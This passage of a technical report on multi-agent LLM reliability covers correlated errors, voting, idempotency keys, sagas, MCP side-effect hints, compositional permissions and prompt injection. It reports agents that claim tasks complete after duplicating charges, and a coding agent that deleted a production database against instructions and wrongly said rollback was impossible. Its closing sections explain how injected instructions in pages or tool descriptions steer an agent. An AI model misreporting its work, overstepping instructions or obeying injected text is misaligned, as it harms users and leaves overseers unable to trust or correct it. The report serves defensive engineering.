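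*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Coming from the same company raised agreement by about two percentage points on this leaderboard and about seven on another with 349 models.

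Both studies found that models share errors, though Kim, Garg and colleagues counted identical wrong answers and Bhardwaj and colleagues counted joint failures. Their results on vendors differ slightly, but a vendor effect this small could easily go unnoticed in an experiment with only two replacement models.

### Shared failures hurt backups and help chains

Suppose two agents each fail 10 percent of the time, with an overlap of 90 percent. If both fail on a share x of jobs, at least one fails on 0.2 − x, so

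x / (0.2 − x) = 0.9, which gives x ≈ 0.095.

| Outcome | Independent failures | 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 1% | 9.5% |
| Exactly one fails | 18% | 1.1% |
| Both succeed | 81% | 89.5% |

If the second agent is a backup that books a hotel when the first one can't, shared failures leave the traveller without a room 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent if failures were independent, so the backup barely reduces the risk. But if one agent books the flight and the other books the hotel, both must succeed. Shared failures then raise the trip's reliability from 81 percent to about 89 percent, because the agents tend to fail on the same trips.

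Both effects come from the same quantity. Let p_1 and p_2 be the agents' success rates, q_1 and q_2 their failure rates, and c the covariance of their failures, which is positive when they tend to fail together. Then

P(both fail) = q_1·q_2 + c, and
P(both succeed) = p_1·p_2 + c.

In this example c is about 0.085, and it raises both probabilities equally.

The 18,000 missions show the same thing. When the two agents in the chain were copies of one model, their individual success rates were 0.606 and 0.629. Multiplying these rates gives an expected joint success rate of 38 percent, but both agents succeeded on 60 percent of missions.

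This direction is easy to get wrong. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* calls the product unsafe for a chain of this kind in its registered hypotheses, but then proves the opposite. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) derives a formula in which positively related errors make a chain less reliable than the product. That formula can't be right, because if two steps each fail 10 percent of the time and always fail together, both succeed 90 percent of the time, yet the formula gives at most 75 percent.

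The product of the step reliabilities never overstates a chain's reliability if success at each step is positively related to, or independent of, success at all the later steps together. This condition often seems plausible for an agent working on one task, since an easy task is easy throughout. In chains of more than two steps, a positive relation between every pair of steps is not enough to guarantee the same result.

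### Limits that need no assumption

If nothing is known about how components fail together, their individual success rates still limit the result. For m components, the Fréchet bounds are

max(0, p_1 + ... + p_m − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p_1, ..., p_m).

A chain of components is most reliable when their failures coincide as much as possible, which makes the chain as reliable as its weakest component. It is least reliable when the failures coincide as little as possible. Ten steps that are each 95 percent reliable therefore all succeed between 50 and 95 percent of the time. Multiplying their reliabilities gives about 60 percent, which is near the bottom of that range.

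For less reliable components, the lower limit is often useless. With four components that each succeed on 75 percent of jobs, it is 4 × 0.75 − 3 = 0, because each component could fail on a different quarter of the jobs, so that no job has all four succeed. The product is 32 percent, and the upper limit is 75 percent.

Measuring how often pairs of components succeed together narrows the possible range for how often all of them do. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each succeed on 60 percent of jobs, and every pair succeeds together on 46.5 percent. The jobs where A and B both succeed and the jobs where A and C both succeed all fall within the 60 percent where A succeeds, so these two groups must overlap on at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33 percent of jobs. All three agents therefore succeed together at least 33 percent of the time, while the Fréchet lower limit based on their individual success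 rates is zero.

Bhardwaj and colleagues turn this reasoning into a linear program, a standard method for finding the smallest or largest value that a set of linear constraints allows. Four agents have 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of success and failure. If x_k is the unknown probability of pattern k, the program finds the smallest possible probability that all four succeed, subject to

x_k ≥ 0 for every k, Σ_k x_k = 1, and
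L_G ≤ Σ x_k (over patterns where everyone in group G succeeds) ≤ U_G.

L_G and U_G are the lower and upper ends of a confidence interval for the success rate of group G, which might be one, two or three agents. The method sets the intervals so that they all contain their true rates at once at least 95 percent of the time. The result is a lower bound on reliability that requires no assumption about how failures are related, provided that the missions are independent samples of the work.

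On 717 missions with four copies of one model, the program used the rates for single agents and pairs to certify that all four agents succeeded on at least 24.55 percent of missions. Adding the rates for groups of three raised this floor to 41.16 percent. The actual figure was 53.3 percent.

Since the four agents had run on the same missions, an ordinary confidence bound on that observed rate would give a floor of about 0.50, which is better than the program's. The program is therefore useful when a company has tested parts of a system together but never the whole. It still requires results from groups of agents run on the same jobs, and separate benchmark scores for each agent are not enough. The number of patterns doubles with every added agent, so the exact method suits small teams.

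### A fitted model can become confidently wrong

Statisticians often model how failures are related. The Gaussian one-factor model, for instance, assumes that a single hidden influence, such as the difficulty of the job, affects every component. Fitting it to the success rates of single components and pairs gives an estimate of how often all the components succeed together.

This model estimates that the three agents above all succeed 39.2 percent of the time. The true figure could be as low as 33.0 percent without changing any of the rates used to fit the model. More data can't correct the model's assumption. It only narrows the confidence interval around 39.2 percent, so if the true figure is different, the interval eventually excludes it.

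Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated this case. With 250 missions, the fitted model's lower confidence bound was at or below the true reliability in 36 percent of trials, instead of the intended 95 percent. With 2,000 missions, this fell to 1 percent. When the data did follow the model, the bound worked as intended at every sample size. The linear program's floor was valid in every trial. They chose the worst pattern that the pairwise rates allowed, so most real systems will probably be less extreme.

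Similar errors do occur with real models, however. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 language models on 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on the same 17 (5.2 percent). A Gaussian model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3 percent. Seventeen problems is a small number, but the 95 percent interval for the observed rate, 3.0 to 8.1 percent, is entirely above the prediction. A company that relied on the fitted model would underestimate how often every backup fails at once.

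### What a reviewer or a vote adds

For an agent that reviews another's work, the important rate is how often it accepts the mistakes that the worker actually makes:

P(wrong result accepted) = P(worker wrong) · P(reviewer accepts | worker wrong).

A reviewer that is right 90 percent of the time overall can catch far fewer than nine in ten of the worker's errors. In the example with 90 percent overlap, the reviewer is wrong on 0.095/0.10, or 95 percent, of the jobs that the worker gets wrong, so it catches about one error in twenty. Real reviewers may do better because checking an answer can be easier than producing one, but their overall accuracy doesn't measure how many of the worker's errors they catch.

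A reviewer from a different model family doesn't necessarily help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of 15 open models on true and false statements, using a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another kind of classifier it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

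The covariance formula explains why. If r is the correlation between two models' errors, then

P(both wrong) = q_1·q_2 + r·√(q_1(1 − q_1)·q_2(1 − q_2)).

The individual error rates appear in both terms, while the correlation affects only the second. If a reviewer from another family is less accurate, its extra errors can easily outweigh the benefit of lower correlation. Across all pairs, the share of false statements that both models accepted ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so the choice of models made a large difference even though the choice of family did not.

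Another way to use extra agents is to have several do the same job and take the majority answer. Software engineers tried this long before language models by having separate teams write the same program. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs often failed on the same inputs, partly because of ambiguous specifications and similar design habits. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that related failures rule out the ideal benefit but don't make the extra versions useless.

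The benefit can still be small. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the number of independent votes that the panel was worth was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

On one dataset, the panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. On another, the panel scored 77.7 percent and its best member 84.2 percent. People disagree on many of the items, and Kohli counted any departure from the human majority as an error, so factual tasks might give different figures. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern on legal questions. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent and the best single model 90.5 percent, although for 98.4 percent of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

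Voting is more useful when nobody knows in advance which agent is best. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models extract hazard warnings from official web pages about chemicals. The weakest failed on 30 of 90 attempts, the middle one on 7 of 87 and the strongest on none. Their majority vote failed on 1 of 90. Voting would have greatly helped a company that had picked the weakest model, but not one that had picked the strongest. However, the attempts covered only nine chemicals, and the evidence is too limited to show whether the vote and the best model differ in reliability.

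The part that combines the answers can also fail. If it fails with probability v, and the agents outvote the right answer with probability f, the whole system fails with probability

v + (1 − v)·f.

More agents can reduce f, but the total never falls below v. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that a voting program that failed 5 percent of the time would eliminate most of the vote's advantage over the middle model. This matters more when an LLM reads several reports and decides which to believe than when a program simply counts votes.

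Reviewers and voters help most when they use evidence that the worker didn't. Wang and colleagues cite a study of programs that approve payments, in which every method that reliably fooled the approvers went through a source they shared. At the same level of safety, counting independent sources instead of votes blocked 0.9 percent of legitimate payments, compared with 7.4 percent for the best voting rule. On the Lisbon trip, three different models that read the booking agent's summary would all see a room for $240 and could approve it. A single reviewer that opened the hotel's terms could find out that $240 is the price per night, even if it were a copy of the same model.

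## Side effects, retries and undoing

The seventh assumption is that a caller can retry a failed call or offset its effects with a compensating action. Look-ups pose no difficulty because they change nothing, but repeating or reversing payments, bookings and messages safely takes preparation. For example, a reviewer that spots a wrong booking is little help if the hotel has already charged the card and gives no refunds.

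### Four classical tools

An atomic transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. A single database can do this on its own, but several companies would need a protocol such as two-phase commit, in which each participant promises that it can go ahead and then holds its resources until a coordinator announces the decision. An airline is unlikely to keep a seat locked while an outside agent compares hotels. The caller also has to mark where the transaction begins and ends, and every participant has to support the protocol.

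A call is idempotent if making it several times has the same effect as making it once. Cancelling a particular booking is idempotent, but creating one isn't. A server can make creation safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to each intended action. The server stores the key with the result of the first call and returns that result if the same key arrives again. The caller must reuse the key when it retries an action and choose a new key for each new action.

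A caller that uses timeouts and retries stops waiting after a set period and sends the request again. The request must be harmless to repeat, because a timeout can mean that the request never arrived, that the reply was lost, or that the server is still working.

A saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987, splits a long transaction into steps that take effect one at a time. Each step T_i has a compensating step C_i. If step j fails, the full sequence is

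T_1, ..., T_{j−1}, C_{j−1}, ..., C_1.

eFlow's transactional regions worked in much the same way. The caller must know a compensation for every step and keep whatever it requires, such as a booking number. It must also accept that other people can see the intermediate states. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) adds that a compensation is an operation in its own right, which needs permission and can fail.

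### A booking whose reply gets lost

Suppose the Lisbon agent buys the $940 flight, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees a timeout and tries again, this time giving the passenger's name as "Ana M. Silva" instead of "Ana Silva".

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes tools that compute the idempotency key from chosen input fields and return the first result again if the same key arrives within 24 hours. If the name is one of those fields, the retry gets a new key and the airline sells a second ticket. The two tickets cost $1,880, more than the budget for the whole trip. If the name isn't one of the fields, two colleagues who want the same flight may get only one ticket.

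A key that stays the same when the arguments change would avoid both problems. The payment company Stripe rejects a request that reuses a key with different details, so an agent that kept its key would get an error instead of making a second charge. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't provide such a key automatically. Under its July version, a client that loses its connection must send the request again with a new request number, so the server can't use that number to recognize the repeat. Akuma (2026), in *Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 servers on AWS*, warns that removing sessions from the protocol did not make side effects safe to retry. The developer of each tool still has to add a key to its parameters.

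*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measures how often agents repeat an action by mistake. The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. In each faulty run, the test environment interfered with one call. The agent saw the same timeout whether or not the action had taken effect, while a ledger recorded what had happened. The table shows how often agents duplicated an action. It excludes GPT-4.1, which didn't complete all its runs.

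| What happened to the first request | Six leading models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| It worked, but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| It worked, but the server reported an error | 8% | 47% |
| It timed out and took effect later | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 75% |

The leading models handle lost replies well because they search for the booking before they retry. This check fails when the request is slow, because the search finds nothing and the agent sends a second request while the first is still being processed. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a slow request still created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services where new bookings take time to appear in search results. Suppose a request takes effect after 90 seconds and appears in search results 120 seconds later, at 210 seconds. An agent that stops waiting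 for a reply after 30 seconds, then waits out the documented search delay of 120 seconds, will search at 150 seconds and find nothing.

Li proves that checking can't solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can remain in progress. If the first request never ran, an agent that always completes the task must resend it within some time T. Suppose instead that the first request is only slow and runs after a delay δ, and that searches lag by λ. If δ > T + λ, the agent observes the same things up to the moment it resends, so it resends in this case too and the action happens twice.

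Waiting works if the delay is short and known. When every slow request took effect after 90 seconds, software that made agents wait two minutes before checking achieved 99 percent success, with success defined as each action happening exactly once. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a one-hour wait achieved only 84 percent, and the average run took 50 minutes. With idempotency keys available on every action, agents reached 92 percent in under a minute.

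Across all the faults in that part of the study, offering keys cut the duplicate rate from 28 to 4 percent. Agents used them in 98 percent of runs without prompting. When an agent resent a slow request with its original key, it never created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1". Client software could prevent these duplicates by assigning one key to each intended action and ignoring any key the model generates later.

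Some safeguards made results worse. When the client retried timeouts automatically without telling the model, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent. In another case, GPT-6 Sol was told that a safeguard would check before repeating any action. The model then asked the human operator for help less often, and its duplicate rate on slow requests rose from 50 to 71 percent. Agents duplicated fewer actions when they had no way to check at all, because they usually asked the operator. The simulated operator always knew what had happened, but a real one may not.

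These percentages don't indicate how often duplicates occur in practice, since Li caused the faults deliberately and the instructions asked for each action to happen exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 percent on faults that an immediate check could have settled. The percentages can still be compared across faults. For slow or repeated requests, differences between tool contracts accounted for 81 percent of the variation that Li could explain, and differences between models for 8 percent. A better model is therefore unlikely to remove the need for keys.

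Clients of other agents need similar protection. Ghumare notes that A2A allows an agent to deliver the same notification twice, so a client that books a taxi when it is notified that a flight is confirmed must recognise the repeat to avoid booking a second one.

### When undoing falls short

Even when every compensating step in a saga succeeds, the saga often doesn't fully restore the starting state. Suppose the Lisbon agent books the hotel for $480 and then can't get the $940 flight. It cancels the hotel and pays a $100 fee, which leaves $1,400 of the budget. If the flight comes back on sale, the agent can no longer afford the original $1,420 plan.

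An email has no real compensation. If the agent has told the organisers when the employee will arrive, it can send a correction, but some may already have arranged a car. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a holiday booking with all three kinds of step: a fully refundable flight reservation, a hotel with a cancellation fee, and a confirmation email that nobody can recall.

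Two worker agents can also undo each other's work without any call failing. One reads a hotel booking and decides to add a night, while another reads the same booking and decides to cancel it. Both decisions make sense when made, but the result depends on which write arrives last. Locking the record during each call barely helps, because the record is unlocked between the read and the write, while the model runs. When Mohammadi and colleagues had four simulated agents cancel and modify the same orders, locks on individual calls left 4.91 conflicts per run, compared with 4.97 with no protection. Locking the order from the first read to the last write prevented every conflict but made other agents wait, which can take a long time because the lock is held while the model runs.

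### Steps that nobody planned for

A developer can write a compensation for each step of a BPEL process, but an agent chooses its steps as it works. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, note that to write recovery code for an agent, a developer would have to foresee every possible sequence of steps. The order in which steps are undone matters too, because a later step may depend on an earlier one. For example, cancelling a hotel account before the booking made through it may leave no way to cancel the booking.

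An agent can also be wrong about what it has done. In 90 percent of the runs where agents duplicated an action in Li's main experiment, they reported the task as completed, and in 80 percent they also listed no action as uncertain. A person reading such a report would have no reason to look for a second charge. The agents also took no more care with irreversible actions, which they repeated without checking in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 6.3 percent for reversible ones, a difference that could be chance.

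In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor building an application with Replit's coding agent, reported that it had deleted his live production database although he had told it to make no more changes. When the agent replied that a rollback was impossible, he tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones, a protection that doesn't depend on the agent identifying which database it is using.

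Agents can also mistake live systems for a simulation. Suppose a developer tells an agent that it is working in a simulation, but a set-up error has connected it to live systems. The agent then has little reason to check whether it can reverse its actions, so a safeguard that relies on its caution may fail when those actions have real effects.

### Recording steps so that a program can reverse them

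Few agent systems offer any way back. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it classified. One of the earlier proposals for agents that use language models is *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), which applies sagas to teams of agents. Its travel example works in this order:

1. A language model proposes itineraries, and the user chooses one.
2. The system turns the choice into a list of bookings, each with a cancellation and a rule for checking the result.
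3. It makes the bookings one by one and records their inputs, results and dependencies outside the context window.
4. If a booking fails, it cancels the earlier ones in reverse order.
5. The model revises the affected part of the itinerary, and the user approves it before booking resumes.

Chang and Geng tested the system on four scheduling puzzles and never had it make or cancel real bookings. Still, the puzzles show why a record outside the model is useful. In one, friends are travelling to a wedding when a traffic alert arrives at 1 p.m. DeepSeek R1 then told a driver to set out for the airport, although under the existing schedule he had arrived there at 12:40. A log would have shown that this step was already in the past. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones probably make this mistake less often.

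Perera and colleagues instead let the agent choose one call at a time while a separate program, RAC, logs every call. After an error, RAC retries if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool that can do the job. If both fail, it goes through the log backwards and compensates for each completed call. It finds the tool that reverses each call in the developer's settings or the original tool's MCP definition. If neither specifies one, it queries a language model. It then reports to the agent what it has undone.

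On customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded 97 to 100 percent of the time, while an ordinary agent succeeded on 82 percent of airline tasks, 90 percent of retail tasks and 45 percent of telecom tasks. A task left unfinished without side effects also counted as a success. The two systems' results diverged when failures were unexpected. In a scheduling task where machines broke down permanently, SagaLLM kept making new plans. With no usage limit, it used five million tokens and carried out 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up.

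In the hardest test, which resembled a real saga, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC managed this in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one and ordinary agents in none. With the stronger GPT-5.4, every method failed in all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the methods, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so its results may understate its ability. Still, no method was reliable, even though the test required only two cancellations.

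RAC's design also carries two risks. If it finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, but the compensation may be missing because the effect is permanent, as with an email. Its published procedure also retries temporary errors without first checking whether the original call worked, so an agent can buy a second ticket if the reply to the first purchase is lost.

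### Holding back what nobody can undo

Another approach is to delay irreversible actions until the rest of the task has succeeded. Atomix, the system of Mohammadi and colleagues, places a small adapter in front of each tool. The adapter records which data a call touches and how far its effects can be reversed. Atomix then treats the calls differently:

- It makes hotel and flight reservations immediately, because later steps need the real confirmations, and cancels them if the task fails.
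- It keeps local changes, such as edits to files, in a temporary copy.
- It holds emails and bank transfers in a queue and tells the agent that they are waiting.

When the agent finishes a group of related steps, Atomix closes the group to further changes. It waits for any earlier work on the same records to finish, then makes the local changes permanent and sends any emails. If another agent has changed a record meanwhile, Atomix abandons the group and tries again from fresh data. In the test with cancelled and modified orders, this prevented all conflicts.

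Mohammadi and colleagues also ran 500 trials in which no email should have been sent, for instance because a later step failed or the agent abandoned the plan.

| Method | Emails sent in error, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Atomix with the email tool mislabelled | 300 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and repeating the steps | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method still delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of trials where the email was correct. Two other methods also sent none in error, but each needed more code specific to the email tool. The mislabelled case shows that the protection depends on accurate labels, which a developer has to write for each tool.

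Atomix's advantage was less clear for ordinary failures. When the researchers made 30 percent of calls fail in τ-bench's retail tasks, Atomix finished 57 percent of tasks cleanly, compared with 0 to 7 percent for most alternatives. Restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state, achieved 53 percent, which is not significantly different from Atomix's result. A checkpoint can save an agent from redoing an hour of work, but it can't restore the world outside the agent, so an agent that returns to a point before it sent an email may send it again.

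A queue can't handle every case. If a task ends with two irreversible actions, such as a bank transfer and an email announcing it, one may succeed and the other fail. Mohammadi and colleagues accept that software between the agent and its tools can't prevent this, and that the tools themselves would have to support a joint commit.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) goes further and holds all outward actions until it has checked the whole task. Meanwhile, the agent edits a copy of its local files. Cordon stopped the forbidden action in all 45 workflows that would otherwise have broken a policy, while the researchers' adaptations of existing defences stopped it in 14. In five separate tests, undoing local changes took about four milliseconds. Delaying outward actions suits a coding agent that edits files for an hour and then publishes the result. It suits the Lisbon trip less well,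 because the hotel dates depend on a flight that the agent hasn't yet bought, and the fare may change before the purchase goes through. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes smaller units, each a cycle of exploring, acting and checking, after which the system keeps only the updates that pass.

A dry run performs the steps without their side effects. McIlraith and Son's interpreter searched real timetables but only simulated purchases. For the Lisbon agent, the purchase tools would return a price and conditions instead of a ticket, and the agent would show the employee the complete list. This catches a total of $1,660 before anyone pays, but it can't catch a card that the hotel later declines. It also requires each provider to offer quotes without a purchase.

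Approval works best at the same point, after the look-ups and before the first payment that the agent can't reverse. A sensible order for the trip is to reserve whatever has free cancellation, ask the employee to approve the plan, buy the non-refundable flight, and only then email the organisers. The request for approval should show the cancellation terms as well as the price. If the agent is retrying after a timeout, it should also warn the employee that the first attempt may have worked, because otherwise they could approve the same ticket twice. Ghumare stresses that when an A2A task pauses for authorisation, the approval doesn't cover later requests in the same task.

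### MCP's hints about side effects

All these repairs depend on knowing a tool's side effects. MCP has optional hints that describe them. A March post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains what each hint means and what a client should assume when it is missing.

| Hint | Question it answers | Assumption if absent |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No |
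| `destructiveHint` | Can it delete or overwrite things, and not just add to them? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat with the same arguments? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties? | Yes |

A client might run a read-only tool without asking, warn the user before running a destructive one, and retry only idempotent tools. The defaults are cautious, so a client that follows them errs toward asking too often. However, many servers supply no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

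The developer of the server writes the hints, and nothing in the protocol checks them, so a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. When the hints were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. Under the specification, clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers when deciding what is safe. A company can reasonably rely on hints for tools that its own staff wrote and tested. For a hotel site it has just found, the maintainers advise enforcing hard guarantees by other means, such as a sandbox or network controls.

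Even accurate hints leave out much of what an agent needs. The idempotent hint covers only repeat calls with the same arguments, so it wouldn't have protected Ana Silva from a second ticket. No hint specifies the tool that cancels a booking, the cancellation fee or the deadline. Deng and colleagues want agent services to declare their failure modes and compensation strategies. Perera and colleagues have added a field to MCP definitions that names the compensating tool, such as `cancel_flight` for `book_flight`. Li wants a standard idempotency key, a way to look up the status of every action, and a stated limit on how long a request can remain in progress. With the last two, the Lisbon agent could find out where to look for its missing ticket and how long to wait before buying another.

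## Permissions and untrusted content in chains of calls

Even accurate hints about every tool wouldn't show whether an agent may use several tools together. The eighth assumption is that a chain of calls is permitted if each call in it is permitted. This can fail when an agent combines harmless steps into a harmful sequence. It can also fail when outsiders put instructions in a web page, an email or a tool's description, because a model may follow them using only calls that its user has allowed.

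### Forbidden results from permitted calls

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can list calendar events, change them and send email. A user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to colleagues discloses the medical appointment. The user had given the agent access to both the calendar and the email account, and nobody had attacked the agent.

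A conventional permission check tests each call separately, to establish whether the user may use that tool on that account. The result for an email is the same whether its text came from a public website or a medical record. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes the resulting sequences of authorised calls, whose combined permissions exceed what any policy was meant to allow. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this permission laundering and cites a study of 20 real agent applications that found 365 vulnerabilities involving several tools, in 19 of the applications. Because an agent chooses its calls as it works, nobody can look for such sequences in advance.

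### Spera's theorem

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026) gives a short proof that approving agents separately can't guarantee that they are safe together. The model consists of capabilities and rules. A rule S → T means that an agent with every capability in S can obtain those in T. The closure cl(A) is everything an agent can reach from a starting set A by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

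The proof needs only three capabilities. Let u₁ be reading a confidential file, u₂ sending messages outside the company, and f disclosing the file, which is forbidden. The only rule is {u₁, u₂} → f. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁},
cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, and
cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

An agent with only u₁ is safe, and so is an agent with only u₂, but together they can reach f. This is possible only because the rule has two requirements. If every rule had only one requirement, any capability the pair could reach would trace back to a single starting capability, and the agent that started with it could have reached the same result alone.

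Despite the theorem, a program can check a team if the rules are known. It pools the agents' capabilities and computes the closure, in time proportional to the size of the rule list. It can also tell whether a given set is a smallest unsafe combination by testing the set, then testing it again with each member removed. This takes n + 1 closures for n capabilities, although Spera claims that the problem is coNP-complete, which would probably make it intractable. Listing all the smallest unsafe combinations can be hard because there may be too many. If a forbidden result has 20 requirements and an agent can meet each in two ways, there are 2²⁰, or about a million.

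Spera examined 900 recorded trajectories from two public tool-use benchmarks to find out how common joint requirements are. In 42.6 percent of them (47.4 percent on ToolBench and 36.5 percent on TaskBench), at least one step needed several capabilities at once. These were ordinary requirements, such as needing both a flight and a hotel booking before issuing an itinerary, so the figure doesn't measure how many runs were dangerous. An automatic rule identified the requirements in ToolBench, and a planned replication on two more benchmarks was still pending.

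Spera acknowledges that the underlying logic is old. Logicians described the same behaviour of joint conditions in the 1970s, and security researchers have long studied how attackers combine privileges. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the method, so Spera has a commercial interest in it.

The main difficulty in practice is that a check can detect only the dangerous combinations that somebody has listed. The model is also coarse, because it treats the ability to leak a file as equivalent to leaking it. Under the rule above, no assistant could both read confidential files and send email, although many people want one that does both. A more useful check would track whether data from a confidential file actually reaches an email.

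### Separately tested updates that fail together

Software engineers call a similar problem feature interaction. A telephone company might offer one feature that blocks calls to a chosen number and another that forwards incoming calls. If Ana's phone blocks calls to a number, she can still reach it by calling Ben when his phone forwards calls there, even though both features work as designed.

In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (September 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues looked for such interactions in agents that update their own harness, the software around the model, including its memory, prompts, reusable skills and tools. In one example, a change to the prompt adds Bob to a group of authorised users, and a change to memory adds a bank account to those the group can use. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

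The researchers used existing methods to generate ordinary updates, with no attacker involved. They ran an agent with neither update, with each one alone and with both. They counted a pair only if the agent was safe in the first three cases and could still do its task with either update alone. They also inspected the runs for evidence that the harm arose only when both updates were active.

| Benchmark | Pairs that passed separately | Unsafe together |
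|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |

That makes 43 failures. The researchers also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together even though each update and each pair had been safe, so testing all the pairs isn't enough either. The rates vary too much between benchmarks to predict how often a real system would fail. All the agents ran on Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model.

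Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. With n versions each of memory, prompts and tools, the number of combinations that involve at least two of them is

3n² + n³,

or 1,300 when n is 10. Each additional version of one component adds another (n + 1)² − 1 = 120. Zhang and colleagues instead keep a map of likely interactions and check one only when a task activates all its parts. This left three of the 43 failures and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action. Agents completed about as many tasks as they did with the full checks. A language model helps draw the map, however, so it can miss an interaction.

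### Data that a model reads as instructions

A BPEL process stored a hotel's reply in a variable. A dishonest hotel could give a false price, but it couldn't add a step to the process unless some program mistakenly ran the reply as code. An LLM agent lacks this barrier because, as Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the user's request and the content of a web page reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model can't reliably separate the user's instructions from those in the page.

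Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it in order to change what the agent does. The text can be in anything a tool returns, such as a search result or a document, or in a tool's description, which enters the context window before the agent has called anything. A hostile tool can therefore affect how the agent uses trustworthy tools without ever being called. This is more serious than the innocent effects of wording on tool selection, because the attacker aims to control how the agent uses its authority.

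Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, measured how often such attacks work on five Qwen models in DTap, a set of simulated workplaces. Instructions hidden in content succeeded in 22.3 percent of attempts. The rate was 3.1 percent for the smallest model, 37.0 percent for one with 9 billion parameters, and 28.3 percent for the largest, which has 27 billion. The smallest models may be less vulnerable because they struggle to follow any instructions. All five are small by current standards, so leading models may do better or worse.

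Willison warns against giving an agent private data, content from strangers and a way to send information out all at once. Like Spera's rule, this one applies to the combination. Removing any one of the three prevents hostile content from making the agent send out private data, although the calendar example shows that an agent can leak such data without reading anything hostile. The Lisbon agent needs all three, since it holds passport and card details, reads hotel websites and writes to the conference organisers.

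### Calls under the user's own credentials

These attacks exploit delegated authority, the rights that an agent exercises on someone's behalf. If a company's agent uses one powerful account to serve all employees, an attacker who redirects the agent can make it access resources that the employee it is serving could not.

A gateway can limit this by running each call under the employee's own credentials. Arcade's gateway, which Partee and colleagues describe, allows a call only if the user has consented to the agent using that service and the tool is on the company's list for that agent. If consent is missing, the model receives a link where the user can give it, and can repeat the call afterwards. The gateway holds the passwords and never puts them in the context window, so the model can't reveal them.

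These checks limit the damage, but they don't prevent harmful combinations of permitted actions. A manager may be entitled to read a salary file and to email people outside the company, so the gateway would let the manager's agent do both. It is also unclear how much the checks reduce task completion, because Partee and colleagues' completion figures compare ways of listing tools, with the same gateway in both cases.

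### Information-flow control

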